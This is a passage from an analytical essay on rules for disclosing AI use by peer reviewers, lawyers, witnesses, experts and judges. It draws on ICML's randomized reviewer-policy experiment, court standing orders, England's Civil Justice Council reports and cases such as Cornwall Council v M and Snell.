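ICML caught only a fraction of the violations. In an anonymous survey that Kim, Deng and colleagues ran afterwards, 165 of 732 reviewers on the conservative policy (22.5 percent) said they had used a language model. The survey excluded everyone ICML had caught, so these 165 had escaped detection. On the permissive policy, 36.5 percent admitted at least one forbidden use, such as asking for the paper's weaknesses. Many who acknowledged inappropriate or doubtful use blamed their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed.

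Kim, Deng and colleagues also ran an AI-text detector on a sample of reviews. It classified 52 percent as human-written under the conservative policy, which banned AI use, and 37 percent under the permissive one. The ban apparently changed behaviour, but nearly half the reviews written under it still looked at least partly AI-generated, about double the share of reviewers who admitted AI use. Detector errors may explain some of the gap, as may the survey's over-representation of winners of ICML's top reviewing award. Some reviewers probably under-reported their AI use even though the survey was anonymous.

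### What a ban does to disclosure

A ban strongly discourages honest disclosure, because a reviewer who has broken it must either sign a false statement of compliance or admit the violation and risk having her own paper rejected. A reviewer under the permissive policy faces the same choice if she asked a chatbot for the weaknesses of the paper she was reviewing, even if she checked each one and kept only the one she agreed with. Her account of that process would help the area chair, but under ICML's rules it would be an admission of a violation.

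Medical journals may show the same effect. The JAMA Network asks its reviewers whether they used AI, and no more than 0.9 percent at any of its journals said they had. Perlis and colleagues suggest that the rate may be low because the network's guidance forbids such use. Authors submitting to the same journals declare AI use more often, at a few percent, although reviewers may also use AI less.

ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* (Section V.B) makes it easier for reviewers to answer honestly. They must follow the journal's policy on AI or ask permission before using it. They must also keep the manuscript confidential, which may rule out uploading it to a chatbot. Those who use AI should tell the journal which tool they used and what for, the same detail ICMJE expects from most authors, and make sure that the review's content is valid. Section V.B doesn't require the journal to pass this disclosure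 on to the authors, who have to answer the reviewers' objections.

Under ICMJE's rule, the flood reviewer could write, "I used a chatbot to find related work." That describes the task accurately and sounds harmless, but an editor would have to guess that the novelty objection came from the search. It would be far more useful to disclose what the chatbot contributed to the objection: "A chatbot pointed me to the 2023 paper and said the methods were the same."

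Kim, Deng and colleagues propose a form on which reviewers could describe this kind of use without stigma. In their example, a reviewer reports using a model, over several prompts, to help check whether a particular theorem was correct. Their survey also provides direct evidence against disclosing only the tool. Of the reviewers who had used AI, 96 percent named at least one product, most often ChatGPT, but the names and subscription types were not enough to tell whether they had complied with their policy.

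Allowing people to use AI may not be enough to get them to disclose it. ICLR lets reviewers use AI to improve grammar and clarity, and its 2026 policy requires them to disclose any use. In November 2025, after complaints about poor AI-written reviews, ICLR had to restate that requirement publicly.

### Whether AI-assisted reviews change outcomes

Hidden AI use in reviews matters much more if AI does more than improve the wording. The earliest substantial evidence that it does comes from ICLR 2024, when reviewers were using much weaker models than today's. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from running a detector on all 28,028 reviews, that at least 15.8 percent were AI-assisted. On a scale from 1 to 10, those reviews scored papers 0.14 points higher on average than human reviews of the same papers.

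To see whether this affected acceptance, they matched pairs of papers on similar topics that had the same number of reviews. The two papers in each pair had identical scores except for one review, which was AI-assisted for one paper and human for the other. Papers with the AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, whose other reviews averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points.

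Matching makes the papers comparable, but not the reviewers. A reviewer who is in a hurry or outside his field may be more inclined both to use a chatbot and to give a generous score, in which case the paper would have received the high score even without the chatbot. The detector, like those used on manuscripts, also could not distinguish text a chatbot had polished from text whose ideas it had supplied.

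AI use has grown since then. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that models had substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of review text at four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) used a detector that Pangram sells, and classified 21 percent of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated and more than half as involving some AI. Outside machine learning, NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) describes a survey of about 1,600 researchers by the publisher Frontiers, in which more than half had used AI for peer review.

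Emi also found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. Emi concludes that reviewers are handing over their judgement to AI, since rewording alone would leave the average score unchanged. This doesn't follow, because lenient reviewers may use more AI.

ICML's experiment avoids this problem because the organisers assigned the policies at random. Among papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy, they moved 1,686 to the conservative policy and left 15,191 under the permissive one. They accepted 27.0 percent of the papers they moved and 26.5 percent of the rest. Mean scores, on a scale from 1 to 6, were 3.31 for the moved papers and 3.32 for the rest. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 percent longer.

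It would be easy to conclude that AI makes no difference to scores, but the experiment tested the effect of a rule that many people broke. The detector classified 59 percent of reviews as human-written for the papers that were moved and 37 percent for the rest, a difference of only 22 percentage points. Suppose AI use raised scores by as much as at ICLR 2024. A rise of 0.14 on ICLR's scale is equivalent to about 0.08 on ICML's shorter one, so the expected difference between the two groups is:

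0.08 × 0.22 ≈ 0.02 points

The margin of error on the measured difference was about 0.04 points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. If AI had raised scores by much more than a quarter of a point per review, the experiment would probably have detected it. Increases and decreases can also cancel out in an average. The flood reviewer's chatbot lowered her score, for example, and another reviewer's may have raised his.

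### Who owns the judgement

Ye thinks that what matters is whether a reviewer owns her judgement, wherever it came from, and that rules about AI use focus on the wrong question. Catching a reviewer who used a model, as ICML did, does not establish which parts of the review she delegated or whether she could defend them. ICML's permissive policy forbids her to ask a model for a criticism, even one she could then check and defend.

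Ye's checkpoints for ownership in peer review would include assessing novelty, identifying weaknesses and making the final recommendation. Help with comprehension and language would get lighter treatment.

The proposal also depends on people being able to admit to AI use safely. Ye draws on interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists used AI widely but kept quiet about it because colleagues might think them lazy or careless. They saw only each other's finished work, so they could not develop shared norms about acceptable uses. Ye calls this a "dark forest of effort" and wants institutions to give people a way to disclose AI use without an immediate penalty. ICML did nearly the opposite because some authors had been promised reviews without AI.

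I find Ye's criterion more sensible than a ban, but an overseer can't observe ownership any more easily than AI use.

Asking reviewers to vouch for their reviews does not help much. Of the ICML reviewers who had used AI, 83 percent told Kim, Deng and colleagues that they would stand behind all the substantive claims in their reviews. Yet one respondent admitted that a model may have influenced them to change their final judgement, and an earlier experiment that the researchers cite found no correlation between reviewers' confidence and the quality of their reviews. Reviewers would soon routinely tick a box marked "I own this judgement". Even a reviewer who chooses 2 out of 5 on ICML's own confidence scale is "willing to defend" the assessment, though they quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

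Questioning the reviewer is a better test. An area chair could ask the flood reviewer whether the 2023 method also works on rivers without gauges. She can answer in a sentence if she has read that paper but will struggle if she hasn't, wherever the objection came from.

ICML already has reviewers respond in writing to authors' replies and then justify their final recommendation, but reviewers have days to do this and a chatbot can help. In the survey, 15 percent of reviewers on the permissive policy said they had used a model to understand, evaluate or respond to authors' replies, a use the policy did not explicitly address. A short conversation with an area chair would be harder to fake. The main track had 90,822 reviews and 1,728 area chairs, or about 53 reviews per chair. At ten minutes per review, each chair would spend nearly nine hours on calls, which few volunteers would accept. Checking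 one review in ten would take each chair less than an hour, and honest disclosures would help chairs choose which ones to check.

ICML could also use the notes that its suggested workflow produces. If the review system stored a reviewer's judgement before she opened the chatbot to polish it, the area chair could see whether her recommendation changed afterwards. Catching the flood reviewer would require storing her judgement earlier, before she searched for related work.

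## Court filings: which documents and passages must be declared

A lawyer who signs a court filing decides which facts and arguments to put forward, and the judge who receives it is the overseer. Unlike a journal editor, the judge has the help of an opposing lawyer with a strong motive to find mistakes, and can question both sides and penalise either. Even so, judges in several countries have received filings that cite cases that do not exist. A language model generates a plausible case name, reference and quotation, and the lawyer copies them without looking them up.

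Existing rules already make lawyers responsible for false material in court filings. In US federal courts, a lawyer's signature certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. In England and Wales, a court can respond to false material by publicly reprimanding the lawyer, making her pay costs, striking out the case, or referring her to her regulator or the police, according to *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, a February 2026 interim report by the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body. A rule about AI has to add something to these existing obligations, and courts disagree about what it should add.

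### US rules, from a first-page notice to marked passages

The United States has no single rule. Districts and individual judges set their own, and the level of detail varies widely.

In the Northern District of Texas, a party that prepared a brief with generative AI "must disclose this fact on the first page", under a dedicated heading. The notice need not name a product, so it is less detailed than tool-level disclosure. The judge can order the party to identify "the specific parts prepared using generative artificial intelligence". Requiring this detail only on request saves work, but the judge has little basis in the notice for choosing which briefs to ask about. Circuit courts in Florida issued orders requiring a similar level of detail in January 2026.

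Judge Nina Wang of the federal court in Colorado requires a certification with every filing that addresses "the use, or non-use, of generative AI", according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, which tracks such orders. Everyone who contributed to the filing must sign the certification and affirm that they have independently reviewed any AI-generated portions and that these contain no fictitious cases. Her order removes an ambiguity in the Texas rule, under which a first page without a notice could mean that the lawyer used no AI or forgot to include one.

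Judge Vernon Broderick, in Manhattan, treats preparing, drafting and researching a filing separately, which is closer to disclosure by task. The distinction is useful because a lawyer who wrote every word of her brief may not count a research query as using AI to prepare it, even though research can easily introduce an invented case.

Magistrate Judge José Arteaga, in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, requires the most detail of these judges. His May 2025 order requires lawyers and people who represent themselves to disclose any use of generative AI in preparing a filing and to "identify precisely what portion or portions of the document contain the generated content". They must also identify "the specific tool used and how it was used", and certify that they have verified every citation to the law or the record. The order therefore requires disclosure at the tool, task and passage levels,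 but not of the prompts. Other US courts mainly expect lawyers to certify that they have checked AI-generated material against reliable traditional sources.

Suppose a cheesemaker sues a refrigerated warehouse over cheese that spoiled there, and the storage contract caps what the warehouse has to pay. In one version, the cheesemaker's lawyer asks a chatbot for ways around the cap. The chatbot suggests that the warehouse gave up the cap by paying earlier claims in full. She finds real cases on the point and writes the argument herself. In the other version, she thinks of the argument unaided, writes the brief and has the chatbot shorten it.

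| Rule | The chatbot suggested the argument | The chatbot shortened the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Northern District of Texas | A notice of AI use on the first page | The same notice |
| Judge Wang | AI used, with no AI-generated text to review | AI used, and the lawyer has reviewed the text |
| Judge Arteaga | The tool, "to find ways around the liability cap", no passages marked, citations verified | The tool, "to shorten the text", the whole brief marked, citations verified |

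Marking passages directs attention to the wrong version, as with the grants officer's two letters. The useful part of Judge Arteaga's order is the requirement to explain how the lawyer used the tool.

It is less clear that the judge needs this information. The argument about the cap is legally right or wrong regardless of who thought of it. The warehouse's lawyer will challenge it, and the judge can read the cases. If the cheesemaker's lawyer doesn't understand the argument, questioning at a hearing will probably reveal that. ICML's area chairs had no time for such questioning. The safeguard is incomplete, though, because judges decide many motions without a hearing, and a chatbot can draft the written reply too.

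These checks work much less well for arguments that a brief leaves out. If the chatbot had persuaded the lawyer to drop a good claim about the warehouse's broken thermostat, the warehouse would be unlikely to mention it, and the judge might never learn of it. This would harm her client, and none of these notices are addressed to him or her.

### Why opponents may learn the tool but not the prompts

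Prompts can reveal a party's strategy in a lawsuit, so litigants have a reason to keep them private that most scientific authors lack. In the US, work-product protection generally means a party does not have to show the other side material it prepares for litigation.

In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Colorado applied this protection to Archie Morgan, who was representing himself in a suit against V2X. The company had asked the court to restrict how he could use AI on confidential documents and to make him reveal which AI he was using. As Kirkland & Ellis' *A Federal Court Charts a Path on AI* (2026) explains, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell held that work-product protection covered his use of AI in preparing the case but not the identity of the tool. She also approved terms that permitted AI use under confidentiality conditions. Two other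 recent cases had reached differing conclusions, so the law is unsettled.

The tool's name was useful in this dispute because V2X wanted to know where its confidential documents might go, and some chatbots keep what users upload. The name would be nearly useless for finding out whether AI had supplied Morgan's arguments. If other courts follow this decision, an opponent will usually be able to obtain the tool's name, which is the least informative detail about AI's influence, but not the most informative details.

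### Argument and evidence in England

In its interim report, the Civil Justice Council started by distinguishing types of document rather than types of AI use. It proposed that statements of case, which set out a claim or defence, and skeleton arguments, which outline a party's legal case, should need no AI declaration if they name the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for them. Under earlier guidance to judges, from October 2025, lawyers who use AI responsibly have no general need to mention it, although this depends on context.

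The Council also gave practical reasons. AI is becoming so integrated into legal software that it may soon be difficult to tell when a lawyer has used it. A declaration would also invite disputes about which uses count, which would take up court time. The Council worried that naming the tool might suggest that the tool, rather than the lawyer, was responsible for the content.

It exempted what it called administrative uses, such as correcting spelling or grammar, transcribing speech and formatting, which produce no substantive content. Members of the working group disagreed about how to classify legal research software.

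New South Wales is stricter about written submissions. Under its Supreme Court's Practice Note SC Gen 23, as the Council summarises it, an author who used AI to prepare them must verify in the text that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant. This requirement targets the faulty citations that have embarrassed lawyers. Because only people who used AI have to include the verification, it also discloses that they used it. Singapore's courts require less. They do not expect a statement in advance, but may require someone to declare that any AI use followed the official guidance.

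England and New South Wales are much closer on factual evidence. The practice note requires an affidavit or witness statement to state that AI did not generate its content. The Council's interim report proposed that lawyers sign a similar declaration for witness statements they help prepare for trial. The Council saw no need for one in statements for earlier hearings.

Evidence is treated differently because a witness reports what she knows, and English rules require her to do so in her own words where practicable. Nobody else can take responsibility for her memory. A lawyer can check a case that a chatbot found, but not whether a witness heard an alarm.

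An edit that is harmless in a brief can therefore distort a witness statement. Suppose the warehouse's night manager tells the company's lawyer, "The alarm went at about two, I think, and I went down a bit later." The lawyer asks a model to tidy this, and it produces, "The alarm sounded at 2 a.m. and I went down shortly afterwards." The edit removes both signs of doubt and makes the delay sound shorter. If the cheese spoiled within an hour, these changes could affect who wins. The Council's proposed declaration covered this case, because it defined generating content to include "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence.

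Rewording was harmless in the grants officer's letter, but in testimony the court also assesses the wording. Passage-level attribution would help here, and the witness's original words would help more. The Council noted that lawyers could use AI to prepare misleading statements if they had no duty to keep notes or recordings of the interview. A recording of the night manager would let the cheesemaker's lawyer compare the two sentences, which he cannot do with only a declaration that AI did not alter her evidence.

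### What counts as influencing a witness

The Council published its final report on 29 October 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* describes its 15 recommendations, which the Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to turn into rules. The report kept the proposal that lawyers need not declare AI use in statements of case and skeleton arguments, and rejected a general duty for lawyers to name their tools. Reed Smith, a law firm, reports that the Council's June update found a strong consensus that existing professional duties were enough for such documents. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, agreed that they needed no new rule.

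Witness statements caused more difficulty. In the summer, according to Local Government Lawyer, the working group was still considering whether any form of disclosure would help the courts or merely complicate their work. It later recommended that witnesses of fact declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the statement's "substantive content", according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Under the interim proposal, the lawyer would have made the declaration, which would have covered only whether AI had generated content, not whether it had influenced it.

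Adding "influenced" extends the declaration to ideas that don't appear in the text. Suppose the night manager describes the evening to a chatbot before she speaks to any lawyer. It asks whether she checked the temperature log, as warehouse staff normally do. She had not thought about the log, but by the time of the interview she believes she checked it. Every word of her statement is her own, so her lawyer could sign the declaration under the interim wording. She should not sign it under the final wording, but she may not realise that the chatbot's question changed her memory. Because questions can change memory in this way, the English business courts already try to stop lawyers from building statements out of leading questions.

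Lawyers have objected that the word is too uncertain. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that they fear it could cover even routine preparation and research. For example, a witness might read an AI summary of her old emails to recall the order of events.

The final report gives a partial answer. The working group says its concern is with "the result of such use, not on the use itself". Carolino (2026) adds, in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, that the declaration would not rule out any particular tool. On this reading, a witness who used the summary may still sign, provided it did not affect the substance of her evidence.

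Asking whether AI influenced the statement addresses the fear that ordinary software will become off limits, but it requires the witness to judge what she would have said without the summary, which she cannot observe. She does know what she did, so she can honestly make a task-level disclosure such as "Before making this statement I read an AI summary of my emails." The opposing lawyer then knows what to ask about. A bare denial of influence would not help him, and a witness would sign it in good faith whether or not it was true.

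A declaration about a written statement might not cover how a witness prepares to give evidence. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026) describes a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court in which the only prosecution witness had notes on their phone. The notes summarised the witness's memory of the night, then set out cross-examination questions with suggested answers. Recorder Hay halted the trial as an abuse of process, and the prosecution appealed. The Council's proposals would not have applied, because they concern civil courts, but a witness in a civil case could rehearse in the same way after signing an accurate declaration.

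### Expert witnesses

Expert witnesses give opinions on questions such as how long a cheese can stay warm before it spoils. They explain their reasoning and answer for it under questioning, so their work is closer to an accountable decision than a factual witness's testimony is. They may have good reasons to use AI, for example to extract measurements from thousands of pages. The Council therefore recommended that they disclose AI use that shaped their reports, rather than declare that there was none.

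The interim report cited a survey by the training company Bond Solon, in which 20 percent of 525 experts had used AI in their expert witness work. It also cited *Kohls v Ellison*, a US case in which an expert drafted his report with AI and accidentally submitted false information. The Council was also concerned that one side's expert might gain an unfair, undisclosed advantage from AI.

At first the Council wanted experts to explain how they had used AI and identify the tools. The final report instead recommends a declaration with enough information for the opposing party and the court to test the evidence. According to *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who helped to lead the working group, expects the declaration to cover the method and why AI was appropriate for the purpose, and to identify the tool only exceptionally.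 The English proposals have thus moved from tool level towards task level.

In the family case *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), an independent social worker instructed as an expert used Microsoft Copilot to produce a parenting assessment, assessments of relatives who might care for a child, and a further report. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the expert's work and that the evidence could not be given considerable weight.

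Copilot might have turned the social worker's notes from a home visit into paragraphs, or it might have supplied the opinion that a parent could not cope, a judgement the court had appointed the social worker to make. A judge could not tell which without knowing what conclusions Copilot had proposed and what the social worker had observed before consulting it.

Cross-examination can bring some of this out. Smith warned experts to expect searching questions if they don't disclose AI use that directly or indirectly influenced their evidence, and told them to start disclosing it immediately rather than wait for a new rule. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar US lawsuit in which an expert's use of ChatGPT to help create his report backfired. Disclosure makes cross-examination more effective, because an opposing lawyer who knows what the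 AI did can question the expert about it. But an expert who has read the Cornwall judgment may decide it is safer to say little.

### Uses outside the main proposals

Before a trial, each side usually has to search its own files and hand over the relevant documents. Lawyers have used software to sort documents for years, and newer tools follow detailed written prompts. The interim report found no pressing need for a declaration, since it had identified no dispute that required a court to step in. But it warned that people may no longer check the final selection, and that the other side may eventually need to see the prompts and test results.

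Using a model to select documents for disclosure deserves more concern than the final report gives it. If the model wrongly classifies a damaging email as irrelevant, the opponent never receives the email and so cannot complain about it. Neither a signature nor cross-examination is likely to reveal the omission. Disclosing the prompts would be unusually helpful here, because the opposing lawyer could read the search instructions and point out what they miss. Under the final report, guidance on this use depends on a separate working group that is revising the rules for document disclosure.

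Translation is an unusual case in which the tool's name alone can be useful. The Council considered allowing publicly available machine translation of witness statements if the party identified the tool. An opponent would have the original statement and could check the translation by running the original through the same tool or asking a human translator.

The argument that a lawyer's name is enough does not apply to people without lawyers, because they have no professional regulator. Many also cannot tell when a chatbot is wrong about the law. The Council thought a declaration might at least warn a judge that a filing could contain fictitious material, although litigants might ignore the requirement. It also did not want to discourage people from using a tool that helps them bring or defend a case. Its final report called for urgent work on guidance but did not settle what people without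 lawyers should declare.

### Whether the rules reduce fabricated citations

Some US courts have backed away from requiring disclosure. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Chicago was among the first to require it but later withdrew the requirement. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. It dropped the proposal in June 2024. A few months later, the Northern District of Texas, whose cases go to the Fifth Circuit on appeal, adopted its first-page notice. These decisions don't show whether disclosure works.

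Free-speech objections probably pose little threat to these rules. A 2026 ruling in Colorado considered whether requiring litigants to disclose AI use violates the First Amendment. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, compares this requirement with other statements that courts require, such as word counts and the names of those who funded certain briefs. Courts do not generally subject those rules to First Amendment scrutiny. The comparison is persuasive for a short notice about a filing. An order to publish every prompt would demand more, and the objection that it reveals legal strategy would be stronger than the free-speech objection.

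Nobody has measured whether fabricated citations became less common where courts required disclosure of AI use. Counting sanctioned lawyers would not answer this, because judges who ask about AI may also check citations more carefully. Sanctions could then rise even if lawyers submitted fewer invented cases.

A fairer test is possible. Judges in the same federal district often have different AI rules, and many districts assign cases to judges largely at random. A researcher could look up every citation in the briefs that each group of judges received, whether or not anyone had complained. The difficulty is that most briefs probably contain no invented cases. Suppose that one brief in 500 contains one, and that a disclosure rule halves the rate to one in 1,000. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level, the researcher would need about this many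 briefs in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.002 × 0.998 + 0.001 × 0.999) ÷ 0.001² ≈ 23,500

The rates are assumptions, but they show why a judge cannot tell from her own cases whether her standing order works. A study of that question would have to combine filings from many judges over several years.

The software for such a study would also be a more direct remedy than disclosure. A court that used it to look up every citation in a new filing could catch invented cases whether the lawyer declared AI use, concealed it or made the mistake by hand. The lookup would miss a real case that a brief describes wrongly, because somebody has to read the case to find that error.

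## Judges who use AI in reaching or writing a decision

Judges are accountable for their decisions, usually to an appeal court. That court normally reviews a case only if the losing party appeals, so whether anyone discovers that AI had undue influence on a decision depends largely on what the losing party can see in the judgment.

### What US federal judges report

In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a short questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals court judges. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026) reports the results from the 112 who replied. About 62 percent of them had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22 percent used one weekly or daily. The most commonly used tool was the AI research feature in Westlaw, a legal database.

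The survey then asked what they used AI for. The 110 judges who answered could choose several tasks.

| Task | Judges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 33 | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 17 | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases | 8 | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 5 | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 3 | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 2 | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 2 | 1.8% |

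The low figure for "informing decisions" is hard to reconcile with the high figure for research. One judge uses AI on broad legal questions "to help steer me towards appropriate authority or precedent", which can easily affect the result. Another judge uses no AI tools but has a spouse who does and who passes on the findings. If any of those findings enter a judgment, AI has contributed to it, though the judge would truthfully deny using AI.

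Some of the answers also contradict each other. In a confidential survey that took about five minutes, 15 of the 69 judges who reported using an AI tool said a few questions later that they did not use AI in their work. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges forgot, or use AI so rarely that they discounted it. Judges reported more AI research by others in their chambers (39.8 percent) than by themselves, but some wrote that they did not know what their clerks did.

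The survey was sent to a random sample of 502 federal judges, but they chose whether to reply, and 390 did not. This weakens Linna's argument, in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, that a random sample provides a good foundation for extrapolating to all federal judges. If none of those 390 had used AI, the share of users in the sample would be 69 ÷ 502, or 14 percent. If all of them had, it would be (69 + 390) ÷ 502, or 91 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about the judges who did not reply. The researchers' 9-point margin of error covers only chance variation in who was selected.

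The survey is even less reliable for answers that few judges gave. Two of the 110 respondents reported using AI to make decisions. Even if the respondents were a random sample, that result would be consistent with about 4 to 110 judges nationwide doing so. Only six appeals judges replied. The survey is good evidence that AI had reached many chambers by the end of 2025, but it does little to show that AI seldom affected outcomes.

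Judges also had a reason to be discreet, because the survey opened less than six weeks after two of their colleagues publicly admitted that AI use had led to faulty rulings. A few judges are open about similar uses. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) describes a California magistrate judge, Allison Goddard, who uses AI for tasks including first drafts of orders.

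### Two withdrawn orders

On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals, in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit involving CorMedix. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyers wrote to him about errors. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit AI Use After Rulings Are Flagged* (2025) reports that the opinion contained quotations from cases that did not exist, and that he withdrew it. Neals (2025) later explained in a letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research, without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers had then published an early draft by mistake, before the usual checks.

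On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, issued a temporary order pausing a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the order quoted text that was not in the law and listed as litigants people who were not parties to the case. The defendants asked him to correct the order, and he replaced it within three days. On 1 August he called the mistakes "clerical". In October, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the case file for a draft, and that the draft had also gone out without the final review.

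In both cases, opposing lawyers found the false statements, but neither judge told the parties at the time that AI had helped produce them. Apart from a leak from Neals's office to a reporter, there was no confirmation until Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges in October. Neals wrote in a footnote to his final opinion that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but did not explain why the draft was wrong. Grassley also asked the judges to restore the original orders to the public record. Neither did, although a copy of Wingate's survives as an exhibit to a motion. If the intern's quotations had been genuine, the parties would probably never have learned about ChatGPT.

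Neals put his unwritten ban on generative AI in research and drafting into writing. The ban exempts AI features built into ordinary research tools, such as the one in his own citation checker. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft and attaches printed copies of the cited cases. The reviewer could use these to catch a false quotation from a case, but would have to look up the statute to catch invented statutory text, which was one of the errors in Wingate's order. An accurate but one-sided summary of the case file would be even harder to catch.

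Wingate says that the errors did not affect the core legal reasoning or the result. That may be true, but the parties cannot check this without seeing what Perplexity produced and what the clerk did with it. Neither judge's list of changes includes telling the parties when chambers has used AI.

### The interim guidance for US federal courts

The federal courts had no national guidance on AI for judges when the two orders came out. Their administrators sent some to every court on 31 July 2025. According to a letter from the Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) to the Senate committee, this guidance cautions judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases, recommends that they independently verify all AI output, and reminds them that they are accountable for work done with AI.

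On disclosure, the interim guidance recommends only that users consider whether to disclose AI use, to whom, and whether doing so is consistent with their other duties, such as confidentiality. A judge who considers disclosure and decides against it has complied. Litigants cannot read the guidance. FedScoop's *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails* reports that the judiciary refused to give the outlet's reporter a copy. The guidance was still unpublished in September 2026, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report that the courts' AI task force expects to make further recommendations within a year.

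### England, Colombia and Judge Newsom

The rule is clearer for English judges, who usually don't have to disclose that they used AI. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), they "are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment. They are personally responsible for everything issued in their name, and they must read the underlying documents. The guidance advises against using AI for legal analysis, or for research that judges cannot verify independently.

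The October 2025 guidance is still the latest version, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued a year later, leaves it in place. The statement prohibits AI from determining outcomes or displacing a judge's reasoning or assessment of evidence, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes its requirement that the responsible judge must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output used in judicial work. This amounts to a standing certification, but the parties don't learn which outputs it applied to. As Legal Futures reported, judges may ask people without lawyers whether they used a chatbot, and witnesses may soon have to declare AI influence on their statements. Judges would not have to make a similar declaration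 about their own use of AI.

Colombia's approach grew out of a judge's voluntary disclosure. In early 2023, Judge Juan Manuel Padilla ruled on appeal that a health insurer could not charge fees for an autistic boy's therapy. He disclosed in the judgment that he had asked ChatGPT questions about the case. La Página reported that a law professor, Juan David Gutiérrez, then asked the same questions and got different answers. The difference does not prove Padilla's answers wrong, but Gutiérrez could not have made the comparison if Padilla had disclosed only that he used ChatGPT.

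The country's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in August 2024 and found no breach of due process, because it concluded that Padilla had reached his decision before he consulted the chatbot. Whether there was undue influence depends on the order of events, but a finished judgment is weak evidence of that order, because a judge can put the legal grounds first on the page even if he asked the chatbot first.

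The Court also set criteria for future cases. Under Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323/24* (2024), judges must show clearly and precisely that they used an AI tool, how far they used it, and where its results appear in the proceedings or decision. This combines task-level and passage-level disclosure. The ruling is unusually explicit about the purpose, which is to let the parties know about the AI's contribution and contest it. The Court ordered the judiciary's governing council, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), to circulate the ruling to every court in the country.

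Judge Kevin Newsom, of the federal appeals court in Atlanta, disclosed his use of AI down to the prompts in his 2024 concurrence in Snell v. United Specialty Insurance. An insurer had refused to defend an Alabama landscaper after a child was hurt on a trampoline he had installed at ground level. One question was whether the job counted as "landscaping". Newsom wrote that the photographs had not looked like landscaping to him. Dictionaries did not settle the point, so he asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning and then whether installing such a trampoline would qualify. ChatGPT answered that it could, and Google's chatbot gave a similar answer. Newsom published the exchanges in an appendix.

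Because Newsom also recorded his first impression, readers get something close to a before-and-after record, although he wrote it all down afterwards. But the court decided the case on another ground, because the landscaper had said in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment. So Newsom was disclosing AI help on a question the court did not need to answer, in an opinion that binds nobody. A judge would need more courage to publish an exchange that had decided the case, since the losing side would search it for grounds of appeal.

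### Whether public reasons are enough

The English position rests on an old idea that judges answer for their reasons, not for how they arrived at them. Judges have always had help that the parties never see, from clerks' memos, textbooks and colleagues. It doesn't matter who first thought of the published reasons if they are sound, and an appeal court can reverse the decision if they aren't. Privacy also lets a judge try out an argument and abandon it. A judge who had to publish every query might stop asking the awkward ones. In United States v. Morgan (1941), the US Supreme Court objected to a litigant questioning the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had reached a decision, and compared him to a judge, whose mental processes a litigant may not probe either.

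Even an honest judge's stated reasons may leave out something that influenced the decision. For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave federal magistrate judges a hypothetical injury claim and asked how much they would award. Some first had to rule on a meritless motion arguing that the claim was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal case. Those judges awarded an average of $882,000, while the others awarded an average of $1,249,000. Presumably none of them would have cited the motion as a reason for a lower award. A figure or phrase in an AI summary could have the same effect.

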